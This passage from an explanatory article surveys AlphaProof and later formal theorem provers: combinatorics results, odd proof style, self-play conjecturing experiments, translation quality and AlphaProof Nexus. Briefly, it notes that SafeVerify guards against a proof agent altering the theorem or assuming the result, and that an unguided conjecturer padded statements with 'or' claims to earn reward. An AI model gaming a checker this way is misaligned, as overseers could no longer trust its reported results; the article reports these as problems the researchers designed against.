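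The formal solution that Myers completed in November 2024 was longer than any Olympiad solution then in Mathlib's Archive or in Compfiles, another collection of formal contest problems. It also depended on additions to Mathlib that reviewers hadn't yet accepted.

### Why combinatorics lagged behind

The two unsolved problems may not be just bad luck, since they match the results that Hubert and colleagues report for past Olympiad problems. Even with the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and in number theory. At those rates, we would expect it to solve 2.6 of the five problems outside geometry in 2024, and it solved three.

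Past problems don't exactly reproduce contest conditions. Google's published statements include the answers, so the prover didn't have to find them. Solutions to many of the problems had also been online for years, and some may have been in the pre-training data. Both differences would tend to raise the scores, though Gemini's success in 2024 suggests that guessing answers wasn't a serious obstacle.

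AlphaProof was also not guaranteed to solve a hard problem every time. In February 2026 a reader noticed that one chart in the Nature paper marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved, although the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. The chart may come from a later run with a fixed budget.

The gap between subjects is too wide for such details to explain. Awkward formal statements, like the one for the snail problem, surely contribute, but AlphaProof also failed on Problem 3, another combinatorics problem, which Myers found easy to state in Lean. That problem concerns a sequence that starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers, after which each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, and so on, and every second term is 1. The problem is to show that, whatever the starting list, either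 the odd-numbered terms or the even-numbered terms eventually repeat in a cycle.

The solution to Problem 3 that Myers formalized in December 2024 was even longer than his solution to the snail problem. Some of that length probably reflects a shortage of ready-made theorems. In algebra, a prover can call a tactic like `nlinarith` to do a long calculation in one step. There is no equally powerful tool for arguments about a sequence that counts its own earlier terms, as in Problem 3, or about paths that avoid monsters, as in the snail problem.

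Myers gave a good example of this, a 2004 Olympiad problem about which rectangles can be covered with hook-shaped tiles made of six unit squares. Readers take it for granted that the tiles must line up with the grid. In Lean somebody has to prove it, and Myers expected the general theory behind this step to take as much work as the rest of a large project on tilings. A prover without that theory would have to prove that the tiles line up before it could start on the part people find hard.

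Weak translation may also have left the prover with less useful practice in combinatorics. A problem about players, tiles or a snail has more rules than an inequality, so the formalizer has more chances to omit one. If it often did, relatively few of the 80 million statements would be faithful combinatorics problems. This is plausible, but DeepMind hasn't published the formalizer's success rate by subject, so it's hard to judge how much this mattered.

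Greater difficulty is a less convincing explanation, at least for 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which contestants found harder than either combinatorics problem. Combinatorics problems could still be harder on average over many years.

With a computing budget 360,000 times as large, the prover's combinatorics score rose, but did not double. If the prover had only needed more time, the score would probably have risen more. The result fits better with a lack of suitable practice or tools.

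One of the proofs in the supplementary file also suggests this. It solves a 2002 Putnam problem that the file describes as combinatorics with a geometric flavor. The problem is to show that, given five points on a sphere, some half of the sphere, including its edge, contains at least four of them. The usual solution draws a great circle, like the equator, through two of the points. At least two of the other three must be on the same side, so that half contains at least four points, counting the two on the circle.

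AlphaProof uses the same idea in algebraic form. It puts the coordinates of two points into a matrix, with zeros in the third row, and uses a Mathlib theorem to find a direction at right angles to both. It then determines which side each remaining point is on from the signs of three sums, and works through the possible combinations. The combinatorial part shrinks to a few cases because there are only five points and Mathlib already has the matrix theory. The snail problem has no such shortcut. DeepMind chose this proof for publication, so it shows what AlphaProof could do in combinatorics but may not be typical.

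### An induction on the number 12

The proofs that DeepMind released in 2024 include explanatory comments in English. Lean experts added the comments afterward because, as one of them said, the code was otherwise "a bit annoying to understand". The comments do not record AlphaProof's reasoning, and the Nature paper omits them.

Without the comments, the solution to Problem 2 has a strange beginning. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, noticed that it opens with an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`, although 12 has nothing to do with the problem. A much simpler theorem shows why Lean allows it:

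```lean
example (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
  induction (10 + 2 : ℕ) with
  | zero => exact Nat.add_comm a b
  | succ n ih => exact ih
```

Lean replaces 10 + 2 with a variable, but the claim doesn't mention that variable, so it is the same in both cases. Only the first case requires proving the claim, because in the second the induction hypothesis is already the goal. AlphaProof's proof has this structure, but it finishes the second case with an unusual command, `congr 26`, where a person would cite the hypothesis.

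After this detour, the proof uses the same idea as an official solution, which is to look at the number ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, this number is 7. When n = 5, the two numbers in the problem are 2⁵ + 3 = 35 and 3⁵ + 2 = 245, both multiples of 7. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. Remainders on division by 7 repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant, because it is a multiple of 7 at n = 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not at n = 6, 12, 18 and so on.

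The general argument is similar. Because ab + 1 has no factor in common with a or b, the remainders of aⁿ and bⁿ on division by it repeat in a cycle. One step before the end of a cycle, aⁿ behaves like 1/a, and

1/a + b = (1 + ab)/a,

which is a multiple of ab + 1 in this arithmetic. The same goes for bⁿ + a. So if the greatest common divisor is eventually constant, ab + 1 must divide it. One step later, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1 and a + 1. A positive number can't be divisible by a larger one, so ab is at most b and at most a, and both a and b must be 1.

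AlphaProof presents these steps in a different order. It first shows that the result would follow if ab + 1 divided the eventual common divisor, and only then proves that it does. Jireh Loreaux noticed that the published proofs often use `suffices`, a tactic that replaces the current goal with a statement that implies it. Another forum user guessed that the code keeps its steps in the order the search found them, whereas a person would rearrange them for the reader.

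The proof matches an official solution but can't have been copied from it, because the problem was new. The technique was already known, since a problem from the 2005 Olympiad also depends on choosing an exponent just before the end of a cycle, so that powers behave like fractions. The prover could have learned this trick from human solutions during pre-training, or discovered it while practicing on translated problems. Buzzard observed that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for every Olympiad problem. He admitted that this made him hard to satisfy, because if a machine solved a known problem, he would suspect that it had seen the proof, and if it solved a new contest problem, he would suspect that it had seen all the methods.

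### Problem 6 by cases

Problem 6 gives better evidence that AlphaProof could find its own route. The function f takes rational numbers to rational numbers, and for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The word "or" makes the problem difficult, because a solver doesn't know which equation is true for a given pair. A person looks for choices of x and y that make this irrelevant. If y = x, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x), so this must hold for every x.

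This leads to a more useful fact, that f never takes the same value twice. Suppose f(a) = f(b), and put x = a and y = b in the original condition. If the first equation holds, f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Since f(b) = f(a), the left side is also f(a + f(a)), which we know is a + f(a), so a = b. The second equation gives the same result in the same way. Setting x = y = 0 then gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0. A human solution builds up general facts like these until they limit the values of f(r) + f(−r).

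AlphaProof's proof does little of this. It applies the condition to one particular combination of numbers after another, splits into two cases each time, and follows each case until it reaches a contradiction or the conclusion. Ten uses of the condition could produce up to 1,024 cases, but most end quickly because they contradict something already known.

Such a proof would be exhausting to find by hand, particularly in an exam. It suits a program that can try thousands of tactics and rely on Lean to keep track of the cases. It also gives a reader less insight, because it leaves largely unexplained what makes f special. The human material in AlphaProof's training may have helped it choose which combinations to try, but the method looks much more like the product of search than an imitation of an Olympiad textbook.

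### What the odd style is evidence of

Kim Morrison, another mathematician on the forum, thought the strange code showed that AlphaProof was more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like Gemini reading human proofs.

In one place AlphaProof writes `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where `u (-a)` would do. Van Doorn pointed out that the `@` signs do nothing, and Loreaux found syntax that he hadn't known Lean would accept. A program that only imitated Mathlib would be unlikely to write like this, since Mathlib's reviewers would never have let it through. The prover must have learned to write this way during reinforcement learning.

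Another forum user explained the pointless steps differently, comparing them to the careless moves AlphaGo made when it was already winning. A win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty, and a padded proof is as valid as a neat one. The comparison isn't exact, because AlphaProof's training penalized each extra step. But the penalty for one wasted step is small, and a search that stops at the first valid proof won't go on to find a tidier one.

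Myers suggested that the useless steps might give the network more computation, since language models sometimes do better when they write extra text before an answer. This would explain the extra brackets better than it would explain the pointless induction. The network writes a tactic piece by piece, so padding gives it more computation before it reaches the important part. But it seems to start afresh from the new proof state after each tactic, so little would carry over from the induction.

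A harmless step could also help the search by giving it more tactics to try. An induction on 12 produces a new proof state with practically the same goal, and the network generates another six tactics for it. Nobody has tested either explanation on these proofs.

Whatever its cause, the odd style is evidence about only some parts of the system. When a forum user asked for more readable versions, Wieser replied that Lean's own formatting program could produce them from the published code. That would tidy the spacing and some of the notation but leave the argument unchanged, including the induction on 12 and every reference to a theorem or tactic from Mathlib. Loreaux was impressed that AlphaProof passed several facts at once to `nlinarith`, some of them proved on the spot by a second tactic, `norm_cast`. People wrote both tactics, though AlphaProof may have come up with the combination.

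Morrison's reading is therefore most convincing as a description of how the prover came to choose its tactics. A prover could have produced the same strange code after practicing on human problems or on invented ones, so we can't infer from its style where the practice problems came from. We also can't infer whether AlphaProof first got an idea like ab + 1 from a human solution or from its own search. Only experiments that change the training material could separate those influences.

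## Experiments that train provers with fewer human problems or proofs

DeepMind's supplement includes no AlphaProof runs without human data, so the best evidence comes from smaller provers that other researchers built without human problems, human proofs or both. These provers differ from AlphaProof in size, language and subject, so they can't establish what AlphaProof needed, but they give some idea of what goes wrong when each kind of human material is missing.

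### Human proofs first, then practice

In Lean, the prover that Lample and colleagues built in 2022 started from Mathlib proofs. They also tried it in two other formal languages, with different amounts of human help.

One was Metamath, which comes with about 35,000 theorems and their human proofs. After training on most of these proofs, the prover practiced on theorems whose proofs it hadn't seen. Before practice, it could prove 61.0% of one group of these theorems with eight tries at each. By the end of practice, it had proved 82.6% of that group at least once. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. In a smaller run, a prover that made just as many attempts without learning from them leveled off at 66%, while one that learned passed 74%. On a test group not used in practice, the score rose from 55.8% to 65.6%. The prover kept training on the human proofs throughout, alongside its own.

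The other language was Equations, the simplified setting in which the training theorems and their proofs came from a random generator. A prover trained only on the generator's theorems never proved more than 36% of a collection of identities from mathematics books. Another prover practiced on the identities themselves, with a similar number of attempts, and proved 91.3%. One of them was

tan(3x) · (1 − 3 tan²x) = 3 tan x − tan³x,

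which took 117 steps. In this small world, then, a prover could do without human proofs but gained a great deal from human problems. The 91.3% counts identities that the prover had practiced on, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

Invented theorems were still useful as a supplement. Lample and colleagues translated some of the generator's theorems into Lean and added them to the training data. Without them, the score on the miniF2F test problems fell from 41.0% to 38.5%. They concluded that training would probably exhaust the existing human theorems, and that provers would need new theorems generated automatically.

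### Starting from nothing but axioms

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) used neither human problems nor human proofs in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Their system, Minimo, starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of one small subject, either propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic or group theory. The same network writes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

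A random network can't write valid tactics, as Lample and colleagues had pointed out, so in Minimo a program called Peano lists the steps allowed at each point in a proof, and the network only chooses among them. For conjectures, the system similarly works out which symbols could come next, so even random choices produce a well-formed statement. Fewer than 10% of attempts fail, because they run too long.

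In each round, Minimo writes 200 conjectures and tries to prove them. At first it proves only 10–20%, which leaves little to learn from, so it also trains on failed searches. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may find a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains as though that had been the goal. In runs without this step, the conjectures soon became too easy. Minimo also rates each theorem by how low a probability the current network assigns to its proof. It labels the tenth with the least probable proofs "hard" and learns to write more conjectures like them.

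Over five rounds the proofs of its conjectures grew longer:

| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen. The researchers tested it on 35 results from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

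Minimo is therefore free of human data in the first two senses, as AlphaZero was. It shows that the approach can work in mathematics, at least for very elementary theorems. Its own conjectures were less encouraging. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the element that changes nothing when multiplied. Both sides are simply e. Minimo had made the statement harder by making it longer.

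Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed library. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and can't use theorems it has already proved, which can make proofs exponentially longer. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to think that AlphaProof benefited greatly from Mathlib, but the researchers didn't test a version with a growing library. Each run also produced only 1,000 conjectures, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million statements.

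### Geometry without human problems

AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's first geometry prover, did reach Olympiad level without training on human problems. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how they made up its training theorems:

1. A program built nearly a billion random figures out of points, lines and circles.
2. A symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, worked out the facts that followed from each figure.
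3. For each fact, the program traced back which parts of the figure the proof needed. Those parts became the assumptions of a theorem, with the fact as its conclusion.

After the researchers removed duplicates, more than 100 million theorems remained, each with a proof.

The most valuable theorems were the 9% whose proofs use a point that isn't in the theorem's statement. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC, it helps to add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so their angles match. The engine can draw conclusions about D once it is there, but it can't add D itself. The researchers trained a network, starting from random settings, to supply such points.

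They tested the system on 30 Olympiad problems, none of which had turned up among the invented theorems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with a network trained on 20% of the theorems | 21 |
| Engine with a network trained on all the theorems | 25 |

A network trained on made-up theorems was thus a better source of new points than rules people had written for the purpose. More training data also helped, though the last 80% of it raised the number of solved problems by only four.

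People still contributed a lot in the third sense. They wrote the engine's rules and included ready-made notions, such as the centroid of a triangle, in the list of constructions for building random figures. Trinh and colleagues say these notions are why the program rediscovered some well-known theorems by chance.

Geometry is also unusually well suited to machines. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that an older technique, which turns a figure into equations and involves no learning, solves two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), this technique alone solves 15 of the 30 problems, and a later system, TongGeometry, solves all of them. However, the problems must be written in a restricted language. *Gold-medalist Performance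 in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports a success rate of 84% on 25 years of Olympiad geometry, up from 54%. The original language could express only 66% of those problems, so people had to extend it to make this improvement possible.

Most of the invented theorems were easy. Only about 0.05% had proofs longer than the average proof AlphaGeometry found for the test problems, but that was still about 50,000 of the 100 million theorems, and each came with a proof for almost no extra work. This method is hard to copy in Lean. No engine with a short list of rules can solve nearly half of Olympiad algebra or combinatorics problems unaided, and a random set of assumptions about functions or sequences is much less likely to yield a useful theorem than a random triangle.

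### Growing new problems from old ones

Most researchers who work in Lean have therefore let their systems invent problems that resemble human ones. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one language model alternates between a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them.

The system still used a lot of human material. Its starting model had already trained on Lean proofs, and the researchers trained it further on examples from Mathlib. They also gave it about 89,000 statements from LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated automatically from ordinary language. They then added an endless supply of further problems to this material.

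The model writes each conjecture from a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a library result that the proof uses. For example, it generalized the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 to the statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The conjecturer learns only from conjectures that the prover solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, which are hard for the prover but within its ability.

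After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was about 13%, from another team's system that practiced only on the existing statements. The two systems started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. Dong and Ma ran a fairer test in Isabelle by continuing to train a partly trained model with and without conjectures. The model kept improving faster with conjectures.

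At one stage of the Isabelle run, the model made 2.5 million attempts at the LeanWorkbook statements it hadn't yet proved, and only 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. A prover learns almost nothing at that rate. By contrast, the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. AlphaProof's matchmaker was meant to limit such wasted attempts, but it couldn't add new statements.

When Dong and Ma retrained the Lean model from the beginning, including proofs of the conjectures in the training data also raised its scores on two separate benchmarks by 2–3%. The final model proved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 3,200 attempts each. That was a strong result in early 2025, but other provers soon did better. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports 88.1% with 32 attempts.

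### Taking the human target away

The Self-play Theorem Prover always had human statements to train on. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, came closer to testing what such statements contribute. After removing easy problems and ones that seemed to be false, they measured how many of 3,323 problems a prover could solve over a very long run. The problems ranged from school to undergraduate level, and a model had translated them into Lean.

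Three copies of the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters, did the work. The solver attempts the problems. For each one it hasn't solved, the conjecturer looks at the problem and writes a simpler one that might help. The third copy, the Guide, scores the result. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

reward = (1 − s) × Guide score,

where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeded. If it solved an invented problem in two of eight attempts, for example, the first factor would be 0.75. Problems that were never solved, or were among the easiest 30%, earned nothing.

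The researchers then removed one part after another. They fitted a curve to the most important runs to estimate the share of the 3,323 problems that each version would eventually solve.

| Version | Conjecturer sees the unsolved problem | Conjecturer keeps learning | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimated 67.1% in the long run |
| Without the Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Estimated 65.5% in the long run |
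| Fixed conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Worse than without the Guide, but better than having no invented problems |
| Without a target | No | Yes | No | No better than having no invented problems |

The last row is the most important for AlphaProof. When the conjecturer could write problems from any area, it produced many that were hard but solvable, as its reward required, but practicing on them didn't help the solver with the human problems at all. The solver needed problems that led toward specific targets, which people had chosen.

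Every version also trained on the 3,323 human problems themselves, so the experiment tested whether adding freely invented problems helps. The invented problems might have improved the solver in areas that the human problems don't cover. The starting model had also trained extensively on Lean, and a model with less Lean training might benefit more from miscellaneous problems.

Bailey and colleagues compare the fixed conjecturer to the Gemini model that writes variants for AlphaProof's test-time training, since neither learns from the results. In their experiment, the solver soon mastered the problems a fixed conjecturer could write and ran out of useful practice. This may have affected AlphaProof less, since Gemini is a much stronger model and wrote far more variants of each problem. The result still suggests that AlphaProof could have gained from a variant-writer that learned along with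 the prover.

### Most provable statements are dull

Without the Guide in this experiment, more than 80% of the conjecturer's conclusions came to consist of several claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the human problems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its claims is true, so the solver has to find the easy claim among the others. That can be difficult enough to earn a reward, but it teaches little mathematics.

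Minimo's group theory conjecture had the same fault. Anyone can turn a true statement into endlessly many others by adding terms, conditions or alternatives, and almost none of them are worth proving. A system can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, and failed attempts to judge whether a statement is hard, but neither helps it decide whether the statement matters. Szegedy had raised this difficulty in 2019.

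Each of these systems needs a way to pick out worthwhile statements. Dong and Ma discard conjectures whose proofs are short compared with the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the human problems the prover hasn't solved. Some odd conjectures still get through, such as the claim that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1, when it is always 0.

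*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler filter. It generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files and kept 3,776 that were well formed and that the tactic `aesop` couldn't prove. Reinforcement learning on conjectures from a given area improved a prover's results in that area. The filter removes trivial statements, but it can't distinguish interesting statements from pointless ones that `aesop` also fails to prove.

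The Guide's standards came more directly from people, because Bailey and colleagues wrote some of their own mathematical taste into its prompt. The Guide is instructed to score how useful a conjecture would be for the target problem, and to mark it down for unnecessary assumptions or a complicated conclusion. The researchers developed these instructions by reading the conjectures from a long trial run, noting what was wrong with them and rewriting the prompt. The benefit was modest, at 1.6 percentage points in the long-run estimate, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1. But the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run.

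Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, look for a standard that doesn't depend on taste. They treat theorems as points in a network and link those that are about equally hard for any prover of a given kind. A conjecturer moves from theorems the prover can already prove to their neighbors. If the network is well enough connected, and training generalizes as they assume, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially.

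That number can be misleading, because a prover could reach it by learning endless variations on one piece of arithmetic. Chen and Li propose counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover has learned. Suppose two provers have each learned six theorems. If the first prover's six are all in one part of the network and the second's are spread over two, the second has more new theorems within reach. A conjecturer that aims for this kind of variety would be less likely to pad its output with minor variations. The proposal is promising, but a system could score well by covering many unimportant subjects.

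Human problems avoid this difficulty because somebody found each of them interesting, or at least instructive, before it went into a textbook or a contest. This selection is probably the main thing AlphaProof got from its million problems, and even crude translations preserved most of it.

### Does it matter how good the translations are?

Dong and Ma checked 20 random LeanWorkbook statements that their system had failed to prove. Sixteen were faithful translations of the original problems, but only seven could be proved. At least nine were therefore faithful translations of problems that were themselves wrong, for instance because the original left out an assumption, and a better translator wouldn't have made them provable. From this small sample, Dong and Ma estimate that the most any prover could prove of the whole collection is between 38.7% and 68.5%.

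The choice of translator affects how many statements a prover can prove. In a test described in *StepFun-Formalizer*, two models translated the same 10,000 human problems, and a single prover attempted all the translations. It proved 4,940 statements from one translator and 4,549 from the other. The difference may not be entirely due to accuracy, because a translation with contradictory assumptions also counts as proved.

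An example from *Goedel-Prover* (2025) shows how small the relevant differences can be. The exercise is to show that if the base-10 logarithm of x is negative, then x lies between 0 and 1. One translator wrote:

```lean
theorem log_example (x a : ℝ) (h : Real.logb 10 x = a) (h1 : a < 0) :
    0 < x ∧ x < 1 := by sorry
```

The prover failed in all 16 attempts at this version, which is false, but succeeded with another translator's version. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −1/2 satisfies both assumptions. The paper treats both versions as reasonable and attributes the difference in results to style. A prover trained to look for disproofs might catch this error, which a person reading the statement would easily miss.

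Neither comparison trained one prover on faithful statements and another on faulty ones, which would be the best test of AlphaProof's approach. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) offers some indirect support for tolerating errors. Its developers altered verified Lean statements to make many variants and trained on them without checking each one. Their model with 4 billion parameters proved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems, while a rival with 671 billion parameters proved 82.4%. The models differ in other ways, so the variants may explain only part of the difference in results. The developers also altered the test problems, and every prover they tried did worse on the new versions. Some of the provers' success on well-known human problems may therefore come from training on those problems or very similar ones.

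Careful human work seems to matter more as the mathematics gets harder. Khaitan (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected cases where people formalizing research in Lean departed from the original paper's wording, for example by changing a definition or adding an intermediate result. Training on 3,431 tasks from such projects raised a model's rate of complete proofs from 11% to 20% on projects it hadn't seen. The share of its statements that agreed with the human versions rose from 30% to 39%. A model trained only to predict how the Lean would differ from the paper hardly improved, so the gains came from the human Lean code.

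### How close any of them comes to AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry, trained without human problems, came close to the level of an average gold medalist on the geometry problems it could express. None of the Lean experiments described here achieved anything comparable. Minimo, which had the least human help, found proofs of at most 11 steps. The Self-play Theorem Prover solved 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam contest, even with 89,000 translated statements to work from. Bailey and colleagues' best system also depended on human problems to guide it. Even *Aristotle* (2025), which describes an Olympiad-level prover, reports training on a large collection of existing mathematical statements that were translated automatically.

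These experiments don't show that human problems are indispensable. Minimo was a small experiment that started with a random network and had no way to build a library, and none of these studies let a system on AlphaProof's scale invent all its own problems. The versions that failed did so because they lacked a good way to choose what to work on. A system that chose well might need far fewer human problems than AlphaProof had, although it might have to learn how to choose from human mathematics.

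## Later provers built on general language models

Minimo and the other small provers had little human material to learn from. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the best current systems typically run on a general language model such as Gemini Pro or GPT Pro, whether or not they write proofs in Lean. These models learn from a huge range of human writing, so dependence on human text has grown since AlphaProof.

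### Olympiad gold without Lean

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, earning a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that it worked from the official problem texts, with no translation into Lean, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions as they would a student's. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days.

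But Deep Think was prepared with a lot of human help. Its developers gave it further reinforcement learning using data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. They also gave it a curated set of high-quality solutions and added general tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart thank about 50 experts for data and evaluations. AlphaProof's pre-training data may have included worked solutions, but Deep Think's developers provided them deliberately. Deep Think was further than AlphaProof from being "without human data" in the first sense, which rules out human solutions to imitate.

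Deep Think could also use human mathematics more freely. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum points out that AlphaProof has to prove any theorem it needs that isn't in Lean's library, whereas Deep Think can cite a known result without proving it, as mathematicians do. Oum expects AlphaProof to get faster as the library grows.

The 2025 result shows that a system can reach gold-medal level without working in Lean. It is much weaker evidence of what AlphaProof needed. The two systems faced different problems and had different networks, training and methods, and any of these differences could explain the higher score. Provers that write Lean were also improving quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and that two other Lean agents,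 AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam contest.

### Inside AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026 DeepMind combined a general language model with Lean in AlphaProof Nexus, a system for open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version and several more elaborate ones.

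The basic version starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, reasons about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file. Lean compiles the file after each edit, and any error messages go back to Gemini for the next attempt. If gaps remain at the end of a session, Gemini adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session continues from the same file. The loop doesn't train a network, and only the file carries over from one session to the next.

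Once no `sorry` remains, a program called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof doesn't rely on forbidden axioms. Without this check, a system that can edit the file might change the theorem or assume the result.

The full version runs ten copies of the Gemini agent, which share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is complete, but not which of two incomplete ones is more promising. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks them seven at a time, and the system converts these rankings into ratings like those of chess players. To choose where to continue, it takes the 64 best-rated proofs and calculates

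score = q + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (v + 1)

for each one, where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and v is the number of earlier visits to that proof. After 100 visits in total, a proof rated 0.9 with nine visits scores 1.1, while a proof rated 0.5 that no agent has visited scores 2.5. This stops the agents from all working on the current favorite. AlphaZero's search balanced strong moves against neglected ones in much the same way.

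The full version can also call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It normally gets 400 simulations per gap, compared with up to 16,000 during training, and doesn't use test-time reinforcement learning.

### Who wrote the open problems in Lean

DeepMind ran the full version on 353 open problems from a catalog of more than 1,200 that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. The system solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of them, both parts of the same question about divisibility, had been open for 56 years.

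People had written the Lean statements in advance. The statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection. The team tried every Erdős problem in the collection as of early February 2026, but Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that problems with Lean statements tend to be those that suit Lean. DeepMind staff also helped build the collection. Eric Wieser and Moritz Firsching co-authored both the Nexus paper and the paper about the collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026). A later Lean system relied on the same human work. *LEAP* (2026) credits Firsching in its acknowledgments with providing the formal statements of all the Erdős problems the system attempted.

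DeepMind also ran a test on open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalog of number sequences and their properties. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 conjectures, looking for interesting but not famous ones, and translated them into Lean. A change in Lean's version later ruled out eight, leaving 492.

To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's correct first terms. For the primes, it would have to prove that the sequence starts 2, 3, 5. This test can expose a wrong definition, but not a mistake in the conjecture, such as "for every n" where the original had "for every sufficiently large n". People therefore also reviewed the statements, and counted 44 proofs whose statements were correct and had not been proved before. Unlike in the 2024 contest, people could leave their work on the statements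 until there was a proof to review.

Mathematicians also chose problems for Nexus from their own research. Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, the first research mathematician to use the system, identified suitable problems, checked its solutions and helped rewrite its proofs in ordinary language. People generally pose the problems, but one solved problem, on the number of leaves in certain networks, came in 1996 from Graffiti, a computer program written by a person.

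### One problem, two systems

Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof can divide the work. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

Lower density is one way to make this precise. For each N, some share of the numbers up to N are sums of this kind. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps coming close to as N grows. Nexus proved that the lower density is zero.

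The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are very close together. A simple pair is 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Take a much closer pair, both roughly equal to some M, and split each number into a multiple of its power and a remainder. In base 3, a remainder with only 0s and 1s is at most about M/2. For 3⁵, the largest is 11111 in base 3, or 121. In base 4, the limit is about M/3. So every sum has the form

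M × (a smaller sum of the same kind) + a remainder of at most about 5M/6.

The remainder can take only about five-sixths of the M values needed to cover everything. The share of numbers that are sums must therefore fall to about 5/6 of its previous value when we look M times as far. We can then repeat the argument with an even larger pair of powers. After 20 rounds the share is below 3%, and further rounds can make it as small as we like. Nexus's proof uses the more conservative factor of 0.99 and reaches the same conclusion.

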